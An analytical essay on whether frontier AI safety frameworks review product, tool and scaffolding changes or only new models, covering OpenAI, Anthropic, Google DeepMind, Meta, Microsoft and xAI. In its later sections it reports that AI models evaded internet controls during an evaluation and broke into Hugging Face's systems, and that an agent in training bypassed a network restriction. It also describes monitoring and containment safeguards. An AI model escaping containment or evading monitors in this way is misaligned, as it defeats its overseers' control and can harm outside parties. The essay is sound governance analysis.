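# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks review product and scaffolding changes or only new models

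## What a safety framework reviews and what can change around a model

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable systems for dangerous abilities and what protections those abilities would require. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and more than a dozen other companies have promised similar policies. These policies cover a narrow range of harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

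Developers wrote their safety frameworks mainly for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. But most customers use products built on these models, and developers keep changing the products between model releases. For example, a chat assistant may gain a memory, or a coding agent that needed approval for every step may no longer need it. Do such changes trigger a safety review, or do only new models trigger one?

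### A model, a scaffold and a product

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. The model takes in text and produces more text, but by itself it cannot open a document, visit a website or recall an earlier conversation.

All of that comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. (Some benchmarks call it a harness.) In each pass through the loop, the model produces text that the scaffold treats as a command, such as one to open a web page. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the task is finished or something stops it. A model that works through a series of actions this way is called an agent. The product that customers get combines the model and scaffold with an interface, default settings, usage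 limits and any monitoring the company runs.

Suppose a company trains a model and first offers it as a chat window. Its answers may be harmful, but they can do damage only if someone reads them and acts on them. Six months later, the company puts the same model, with unchanged weights, into an agent that can edit the user's files, operate a browser, keep notes between sessions and start scheduled tasks unattended. An error, or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, can now lead the agent to delete a folder without anyone acting on its output. Whether these changes make a catastrophe more likely is a separate and much harder question.

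Real launches seldom separate new tools from a new model this clearly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product close to the agent in the example, with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model or product to report its safety tests. But OpenAI also introduced the product as a new model, from the same family as its earlier o3. So we can't tell just from OpenAI's publishing safety findings for that launch whether the new tools would have been enough to prompt a review.

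### Four changes that need no new model

Here, a product change means a change in what a deployed model can access, remember or do unasked, made without training a new model. Four kinds come up often.

*Memory* gives a model information from earlier sessions without further training. The scaffold saves notes or past conversations and inserts them into later prompts, so a half-finished task, or an instruction planted by an attacker, can persist after the conversation ends.

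*Tool integrations* are connections that let a model read from or act on other software, such as a browser, a terminal, a mailbox, or a company's customer database. Each one adds to the model's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities to act it has been given.

With *background execution*, the product runs the model while no one is watching, whether on a schedule, in response to an event, or over a job that lasts for hours. The model can do more before anyone checks, even if it does nothing that it couldn't have done with its user present.

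*Permission defaults* determine which actions an agent may take without asking, unless the user changes them. If an agent's default changes from requesting approval for every command to requesting it only for deletions, the agent has the same tools but its user has fewer chances to refuse.

The effects of the four kinds of change compound. A mail integration that drafts replies for the user's approval is a modest addition. If a company then adds an overnight schedule and removes the approval step, the product sends mail in the user's name while the user sleeps. The company could ship these small changes months apart.

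### The steps of a framework review

A framework review is an assessment of capabilities or safeguards that a developer makes under its safety framework, as distinct from the testing any software company does before a release. I use OpenAI's 2025 text as an example because it describes the whole sequence of steps, though other developers arrange them differently.

A safety framework review begins with a trigger, the event or date that requires the developer to act. The trigger is usually the planned release of a new frontier model, although OpenAI's framework also covers some changes to existing models, and Anthropic now reports on a schedule.

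OpenAI then tests the model's capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Every covered model undergoes automated evaluations. If these leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system do harm) or a laboratory study. The biological tests cover five stages of an attack, from first idea to release of the agent. They also measure how well the system uses relevant tools, such as those for ordering precursor materials online.

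Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. OpenAI commits to testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds and the best scaffolds available at the time. It still treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving after the test.

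The developer next compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it significantly expands an existing route to severe harm, for example by automating whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented new route. Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that more evidence is needed. The group bases this judgement on all the evidence rather than on a test score alone.

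It is hard to separate a model from its surroundings when deciding whether it has met a capability threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, "with the right tools and access". The designation applies to the model but assumes tools and access that someone has to provide.

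If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff then review the safeguards. They write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, matches protections to each, gives evidence that the protections work and estimates the remaining risk. The two main routes to harm they consider are a malicious user and a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously. For a misaligned model, one argument OpenAI allows is that the model can't do the damage because restricted permissions and the system's design deny it the output channels or persistence it would need. This argument depends on those restrictions staying in place, so a new memory feature or a looser default setting could weaken it even if the model's test scores didn't change.

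The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and one at the Critical level must have them during development too. All of this happens inside the company that wants to launch the product, which is one reason outsiders give so much weight to the last step, publication.

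For major deployments, OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying, with room to redact. The company's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists earlier launches for which it had released findings. The list includes Operator, an agent that uses a browser, and deep research, a tool for multi-step research, as well as models such as GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI had therefore already published framework findings under product names. Anthropic has moved to regular Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, which assess the risks of its models together. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a governance research institute, these reports come every three to six months and cover all publicly deployed models.

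### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer state what level of capability it could safely handle with its current protections, and when it would stop until those protections improved. A good policy would have five parts: limits on capability, the protections needed at each stage, an evaluation procedure to catch early warnings, a planned response (including readiness to pause), and a way to hold the developer accountable. METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because test results would determine when to halt. It did not intend the policies to replace regulation.

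In the proposal from which the frameworks descend, METR explains in a footnote that "scaling" includes improvements in plugins and tools, prompting and fine-tuning, not only larger training runs. The idea that changes around a model count is therefore as old as the frameworks, at least in that proposal.

Anthropic put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework that inspired it. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) committed to running its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more hardware, so the only numerical trigger was tied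 to training. However, some of the framework's thresholds concerned a "tool-augmented model".

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France, then expected in early 2025. The commitments are voluntary and apply to "models or systems" throughout. The companies also agreed that their risk assessments should consider the context of deployment as well as a model's capabilities.

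Any claim about what the frameworks cover needs a date, because the companies keep revising them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than five months after a complete rewrite. The second version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was working on a replacement. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises its practices for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI and overlaps with the other framework.

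### Text, conduct and publication

People who argue about whether developers "review" product changes are often arguing about different things: what the framework's text covers, what the developer did, or what it published. Any of these can differ from the others.

Anthropic gave a small example in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. The policy required evaluations every three months, and the company had finished its latest round three days late. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right. But nobody could have found them by reading the policy, and outsiders know of them because the company chose to disclose them.

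When it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, OpenAI's advisory group makes the final decision, and the company's promise to publish applies only to major deployments. If the group considered a new memory feature and decided that it fell outside the framework, OpenAI would have fully followed its own rules, and the public might never hear of it. A missing system card is therefore weak evidence that no review took place, and a card published for some other product is also weak evidence of a review.

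There are three main views on what the frameworks should cover. The first is that a developer should test each model once, with strong tools, and leave a wide enough safety margin between the result and the threshold to absorb later improvements. The second is that features like memory and integrations mostly bring familiar risks of privacy loss, fraud and error, which ordinary product review can handle while the frameworks focus on catastrophic risks. The third is that danger depends on the whole system, so developers should assess a model together with its tools, memory and permissions, and reassess it when those change significantly. The choice between these views depends a good deal on how much a better scaffold adds to a model already tested with a good one, and on whether wider access can bring about severe harm without any change in the model's underlying ability.

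## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks say starts a review

A change to an existing model can lead to a review under either company's framework, but neither company promises to review a feature just because it is new. OpenAI's staff must judge whether the change could affect the risk of severe harm, and if they decide it couldn't, the framework requires nothing more. Anthropic mostly follows a schedule, reassessing its deployed models every few months regardless of what has changed around them.

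### OpenAI's test for what the framework covers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any "new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that level. Because the framework applies to deployments, an updated product can qualify even if the model's weights stay the same.

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

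- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially raises the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use
- any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding "significant new features", if the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report then no longer reasonably applies
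- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) whose capabilities turn out to have risen unexpectedly far

OpenAI tests every frontier model before release, without anyone first having to argue that it might be dangerous. Before the framework applies to an agent, a feature or an incremental update, someone must make a judgement about what a review is meant to find out. This is nearly circular for incremental updates. Nobody plans to look for an unexpected rise in capability, so some other test has to reveal it before the framework requires its own tests.

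The entry for agents could cover a new scaffold around an old model, because an agent is a model in a scaffold. But the agent has to advance the capability frontier. If OpenAI offered an agent no more capable than its best existing one to a hundred million more people, or let it run overnight, this entry wouldn't apply, even if the agent then made many more mistakes in total.

### When a new feature qualifies

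Suppose a model tests below the High threshold in all three of OpenAI's risk areas. OpenAI has a Capabilities Report for the model and little reason to write a Safeguards Report. A new connection to users' mailboxes would start a review only if it might plausibly raise the model to High, for example by letting it automate whole cyberattacks that it couldn't complete before. Access to mail is unlikely to do that. OpenAI also tests its models with the best scaffolds available, so its staff can often argue that the original tests already accounted for tools of this kind. The company could therefore connect the model to every customer's mailbox without a review and still comply with the framework.

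Once a model reaches High, OpenAI needs a Safeguards Report, and a feature can then start a review in a second way, by undermining a protection that the report relies on. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards against a misaligned model includes human approval of an agent's actions, limits on its tools, internet access and credentials, and limits on how much it can retain over time. Looser permission defaults, new integrations and memory each relax something on that list. If the report relied on those safeguards, it would no longer accurately describe the product.

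But OpenAI can also claim that a model has sound values, that it follows instructions reliably or that monitors would catch it in time. If the argument rested on claims like these instead, the report might still apply after a change of defaults. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most deployments need few new ones and little new stress-testing. That is sensible engineering, but it means the company will usually conclude that the old report still applies. Outsiders can seldom check that conclusion. For a major deployment of a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards, but it doesn't promise to publish the report itself.

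*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 text, credits OpenAI with taking misalignment during internal use seriously, which the earlier framework had barely done. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure the company has to be that a protection works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". I think this objection to the safeguards sections also applies to the triggers for a safety review. Without a stated standard for how good a Safeguards Report must be, it is hard to tell when a new feature has made one inapplicable.

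A footnote in OpenAI's framework covers models derived from one that the company has found doesn't reach High. Versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with less precise weights, to save memory) ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The footnote doesn't mention features, but OpenAI takes the same approach in the rest of the scope section, treating a cleared model as cleared until someone has a reason to think otherwise.

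### Who decides, and who has to ask

The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, and the board may reverse a decision. These rules apply once someone has raised a question. The framework doesn't require product teams to send the group every new feature, or to record why they thought a feature was too minor to send.

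The closest OpenAI's framework comes to requiring a safety review of product changes is in an appendix on security. For models at the High level, OpenAI requires a formal process to authorise, document, test and approve all changes to its systems, applications and infrastructure before deployment. There should therefore be a written record of product changes to these models. But OpenAI presents the process as a defence against attackers, and it doesn't require anyone to check whether a change affects the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report.

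Employees have some ways to press for a review. Any of them can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive material. These rights help only if an employee knows about a feature and suspects that it needed a review.

A few events can start work under the framework without a launch. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. It also watches for new elicitation methods and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development, it will pick a version to assess before release.

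The framework sets no date by which OpenAI must test a deployed model again. OpenAI promises a review at least once a year, but only of the framework document. The 2023 beta tied new evaluations to a doubling of effective compute. Version 2 has no such figure, so every trigger except the release of a frontier model now depends on words like "plausible", "significant" and "reasonably".

### The Frontier Governance Framework

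OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework deals with changes after release more directly than its Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new framework supplements it.

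OpenAI's newer framework sets a much lower bar for harm than its Preparedness Framework, which sets the bar at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI describes most of its work on both as exploratory. The lower bar matters for product changes because an agent that holds credentials for many companies' systems could conceivably do a billion dollars of damage, whereas few people would connect a new integration with thousands of deaths.

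This document contains OpenAI's clearest written trigger for reviewing a product change. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, the company keeps a Model Report, which records its assessment of the model's risks and the measures against them. OpenAI will update the report, after a fresh risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include further training that materially changes what the model can do, a serious incident, and cases where "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The last example doesn't require the model to become more capable, so connecting the same model to a browser or a customer database would be enough if it materially increased risk.

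The wording still leaves gaps. The integrations have to be with OpenAI's systems, and it is unclear whether the model's "use" includes products that outsiders build on the model. Someone also has to notice the added risk before there can be reasonable grounds to believe it exists. The restriction to models under EU law may matter less than it seems, since companies often sell the same model in Europe and elsewhere.

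OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If staff described those conditions in terms of features, such as the agent being able to send email without approval, product teams would know in advance which launches needed a new assessment. OpenAI doesn't specifically promise to publish the conditions, so outsiders may never learn whether staff write them this way.

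The document also says OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The exception for unchanged capabilities matters most here. A model might gain memory, a browser and an overnight schedule after its last report while its weights stay the same. It would score the same on any test that already supplied good tools, so OpenAI could reasonably say that its capabilities haven't materially changed and skip the update. The separate duty to act when integrations materially increase risk would still stand, but it depends on somebody noticing the increase, and regular checks are meant to catch increases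 that nobody has noticed. The exception for an imminent new model has a different weakness, because the old model may stay in use for months after its successor arrives.

OpenAI also says that it "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update. It may do this, for example, when it releases an updated model or has any reason to think that a model's risk profile has materially changed. This is a sensible answer to the circularity in the Preparedness Framework, because a quick test could show whether a doubtful feature deserves a full review. But these evaluations are optional, so OpenAI could run none and still comply with its own text.

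### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI has been revising the rules that both documents describe. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and Constantin added that outside organisations would take part. The decision was prompted by early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and by a breach in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

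Neither event involved a new feature in a product that customers already had. OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), focuses on monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. So there is no particular reason to expect the rewrite to tighten the rules on product changes, though it could.

OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Preparedness Framework's rule for models in development also depends on a forecast of how dangerous they might be, and its rule for features depends on a judgement about whether they could matter. With any kind of trigger, if a review starts only after someone estimates that the danger is high enough, an estimate that is too low means that no review takes place to correct it.

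One of the new safeguards depends on whether a model has access to tools. Constantin reports that since 7 August OpenAI has required its new monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools. The monitoring samples every token (a small unit of text that a model processes), aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. The rule doesn't start a review, but it shows that OpenAI can write a requirement that takes effect as soon as a particular model has tools, without anyone first judging how dangerous those tools are.

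As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it applied the existing framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Instead, it described the safeguards for Astra in a post.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper's ideal was a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify these practices but did not make clear whether this was the new Preparedness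 Framework. Around 10 November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were about a system for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and violence prevention.

### Reviews at each stage

On 18 November OpenAI described a practice that comes closer to reviewing access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), deployment to employees, and deployment to the public. A model has to pass a safety review to advance to the next stage. At each stage OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access".

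The step from research to internal use shows why access is among the things that start a review. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's post, once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems on which the company develops and runs its AI.

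Before that step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can spot unsafe behaviour in its reasoning and actions. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and others replay past work from Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI also turns on the same cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers that it uses for the public. Employees who use Codex must generally run it with Auto-Review, which checks actions that look risky and hands them back to the user.

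OpenAI now says that moving a model from a sandbox to use by its own staff calls for a review, before any customer sees the model, because what the model can access changes even if its weights stay the same. People who want product changes reviewed have been asking for this principle, that a change in access should start a review.

It is less clear how far the principle extends after release. Before a public launch, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alarms its monitors raised during internal use. But external deployment is the last stage, so adding memory or an overnight schedule to a public product six months later doesn't automatically trigger another stage review. OpenAI's promise to evaluate its protections "at each stage" could mean that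 it keeps evaluating them as access grows, or that it evaluates them once when a model enters each stage.

日本時事新聞 reports that, after launch, OpenAI relies partly on retrospective investigations, in which AI agents and human reviewers search for accounts involved in cyber or biological misuse, copying the model, or misbehaviour by the model itself. These investigations may well uncover harm that a new feature has made possible, but only once people are using it.

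It is also unclear whether the stage reviews count as framework reviews. OpenAI says the advisory group that runs the Preparedness Framework "may" review the decisions, with oversight by the board's safety committee, so a stage review could go ahead without the advisory group.

A review at one stage also does not cover every product built on the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes wider testing across deployment harnesses as an active focus, which implies that current coverage is incomplete. It also warns that internal use reflects the working habits of OpenAI's own researchers, so findings from that stage may not hold elsewhere. A model that behaves well in Codex at OpenAI might behave differently in a product with other tools and less expert users.

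An incident can start a review much faster than a launch does. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September an agent in training got past a network restriction and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. But this kind of review starts only after an alarm, and a risky feature that works as designed may never trigger one.

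### Anthropic's changing clock

Anthropic has always relied less on judging individual changes. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute from new training, even if that came partway through a run. It also committed to testing every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tooling, which could make an existing model more dangerous.

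Testing on a schedule like this doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a particular feature. If someone invents a scaffold that makes an old model much better at hacking, the next round of tests should show it, provided the testers use that scaffold or one as good. But the tests measure capability, and many product changes don't affect capability. A coding agent that stops asking for approval will score the same as before. The three-month rule therefore covered improvements in scaffolding but didn't review what Anthropic's customers could let the model do.

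In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's framework allowed more time before enhancements to a model triggered a review. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute had increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other enhancements had accumulated since the last assessment. Anthropic counted the enhancements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much they added.

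Anthropic said it made the change because a three-month schedule would have forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic had just admitted that some of its first-year evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, and a careful test twice a year may well find more than a hurried one every quarter. But the longer interval also doubled how long a better scaffold could go untested. The policy partly made up for this by letting staff run preliminary assessments on existing models as needed to see whether a full assessment was called for. These again depended on someone deciding that they were needed, and the main advantage of a fixed schedule was that it didn't require that decision.

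In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced the schedule for tests with one for publishing Risk Reports, which now come every three to six months. These reports suit product changes better than capability tests do, because they assess the risk from deployed models and can consider what those models are connected to and how much people trust them. Any feature Anthropic has launched since the previous report is part of the situation the next one describes, but Anthropic decides whether the report discusses that feature.

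The policy also provides for an off-cycle assessment between the regular reports. Under version 3.4, of July 2026, a model significantly more capable than those the latest report covered triggers this assessment, but new tools or permissions for an existing model do not.

This fits poorly with another part of the same policy. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where a system pursuing the wrong goals could do serious and lasting damage. Whether a system meets that threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on it and how much access it has to sensitive assets, as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic or its customers could therefore bring an existing model closer to the threshold without further training, by giving it more credentials and relying on it for more tasks.

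Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in January and in February gives an existing model broad access to systems it couldn't previously use. The model is no more capable than it was in January, so the off-cycle trigger doesn't apply. Anthropic may choose to assess the change immediately, but its policy allows the assessment to wait for the next regular report, due between April and July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no such deadline for a feature that the company's staff have judged too minor to review.

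## What other developers' frameworks and the law say starts a review

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon have also published safety frameworks, which differ considerably in how they treat new software around an old model. Meta lists tools and scaffolding among the changes that can require a new safety report. Microsoft and xAI reassess their models on a schedule, as Anthropic does, whereas Google DeepMind reassesses mainly after further training. Laws in California and the European Union have shaped several of these frameworks, but companies still have to judge whether a particular change matters.

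### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) commits Google to assessing a new frontier model "prior to the first external deployment". The assessment measures how close the model is to Google's capability thresholds, which cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the risk.

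For later versions of the model, Google decides whether it has made a "substantial modification". It commits to another full assessment only if the new version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks. Staff judge this with a quicker check of factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. They typically run the check after a round of post-training, which refines a model after its main training run.

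Adding memory or a browser doesn't require any post-training, so this procedure gives Google's staff no obvious occasion to run the check. Google also groups versions of a model by the training run that produced their basic abilities, which suggests that a "version" means a set of weights, not a product. The framework doesn't set a general timetable for retesting either. Google promises periodic reviews only for models so capable of stealth and so aware of their situation that it can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

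When Google DeepMind tests a model, it tries to use scaffolding that reflects the systems people will probably build with the model. It also expects that any acceleration of AI research will come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It gives this as a reason not to impose the most burdensome protections on the model's weights, but it doesn't promise to review the workflows.

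At Google, a new use of an existing model can start a review in one case. Once a model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment, the governance body must accept the remaining risk before any "high-risk internal deployment", such as letting employees use the model to build internal security infrastructure. Google has no similar rule for a new feature in a product that customers already use.

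*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions. It is more critical of the governance section, which leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree. Outsiders therefore can't tell who at Google decides whether a modification is substantial.

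Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is also built around thresholds for what a model can do. Amazon has described it as requiring a risk assessment before every release. Under that description, whether a new feature gets a review depends on whether Amazon counts adding it to an existing model as a release.

### Meta's clause on tools and scaffolding

Meta comes closest to stating directly whether it reviews product and scaffolding changes or only new models. In April 2026, it announced a new version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Under this framework, Meta publishes a "preparedness report" when it releases a frontier model, setting out its risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for deploying.

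Meta also promises a report when it releases an existing model with significant changes that "materially increase capabilities in preparedness-relevant domains", meaning cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Its examples include the "integration of new tools, scaffolding, or workflows", such as code execution or agent scaffolding, so new software around an unchanged model can trigger a report.

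Meta's promise is firm once a change meets the description, although Meta qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate". Deciding which changes are material is harder. Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after "non-material" fine-tuning, scaffolding or tool integration, even if the change makes the model somewhat more capable in a dangerous area. Such a change needs no new report. Meta gives no figure for how large an improvement must be to count as material, and a company that adds tools one at a time could judge each of them non-material.

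Meta separately promises to update a report promptly when circumstances change enough to materially alter its earlier risk assessment. One example is deploying the model "with more affordances relative to prior versions". This may matter more for product changes than the clause on scaffolding does, because a model can gain affordances, such as the ability to send email unattended, without getting any better at a test. However, Meta illustrates the point with a move from closed access to an open release, which is a much bigger step than adding a feature, so it is unclear how small a change would trigger an update.

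Meta's rules begin to apply before a general launch. Meta will do a preliminary assessment before trying out a new version on a small percentage of users if that version is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a catastrophic risk area. Meta also recognises that a model could reach the highest risk level while staff are still building scaffolding around it.

Meta also puts every new launch through a mandatory risk review. A memory feature would therefore get some scrutiny even if nobody thought it needed a preparedness report. But this is a company-wide process, and Meta doesn't present it as a new test against the catastrophic risk thresholds.

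### Microsoft's and xAI's schedules

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's later document, begins with a screening test in which staff run the model on difficult benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering, planning and tool use. Staff do this at several points in training and before deployment, then must repeat it "at least every six months" to measure progress from "fine-tuning and tooling".

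If the screening shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses specific dangers in more depth. For this, testers connect the model to whatever tools and plugins would most improve its performance at the dangerous task.

Like Anthropic's early tests, the screening wouldn't detect changes such as overnight running or looser permissions, because they wouldn't affect the scores. Microsoft promises to repeat the deeper assessment after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", and a risk profile could reasonably include what a model has access to. But both of Microsoft's examples involve fine-tuning, and its staff decide whether a change is material.

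Microsoft screens models that fall under frontier AI laws, as well as its own or other companies' models that it has fine-tuned using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The fine-tuning rule wouldn't apply if a product team gave another developer's model new tools but left its weights unchanged, however much the tools added to what the model could do. Microsoft leaves risks that depend heavily on the use and setting to its broader AI governance programme, which covers all its systems.

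xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. The company will carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models "at least once a year". It also lists events after which it "may" run smaller evaluations:

- the release of an updated model
- a serious incident
- a material increase in risk from the model's use or its "integrations into xAI's systems"
- any other reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed

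xAI commits to the yearly assessment but has discretion over the smaller evaluations. It could therefore conclude that an integration had materially increased risk, run no evaluation and still comply with the clause on smaller evaluations, although it promises more generally to keep risks at an acceptable level. If it launched a feature the week after a yearly assessment, the next full assessment might be almost a year away.

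This is a bit surprising, because xAI clearly thinks scaffolds and features affect danger. It warns that models in "agentic harnesses" can already give attackers meaningful help with finding targets and developing exploits. Its possible safeguards include limiting some features to trusted users and offering fewer features in consumer apps. If withholding a feature can make a model safer, adding it back later could undo some of that safety, but the framework leaves any evaluation at that point optional.

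### What the EU's code and California's law add

The companies wrote many of these clauses to comply with two sets of legal rules. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice covers updates to a developer's Model Report and lighter evaluations between full assessments.

OpenAI and xAI both drew on the code, and their clauses on integrations are nearly identical. Both clauses cover only integrations with the company's own systems that materially increase risk, and neither explicitly mentions tools. xAI's text appeared about a month after OpenAI's, and some of its other sentences match OpenAI's almost word for word, so xAI may have borrowed the clause. The similarity is therefore weak evidence of the code's own wording.

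OpenAI commits to completing a risk assessment, and updating its report as appropriate, if an integration has undermined the basis for accepting a model's risks. xAI says only that it may run a smaller evaluation when an integration is risky.

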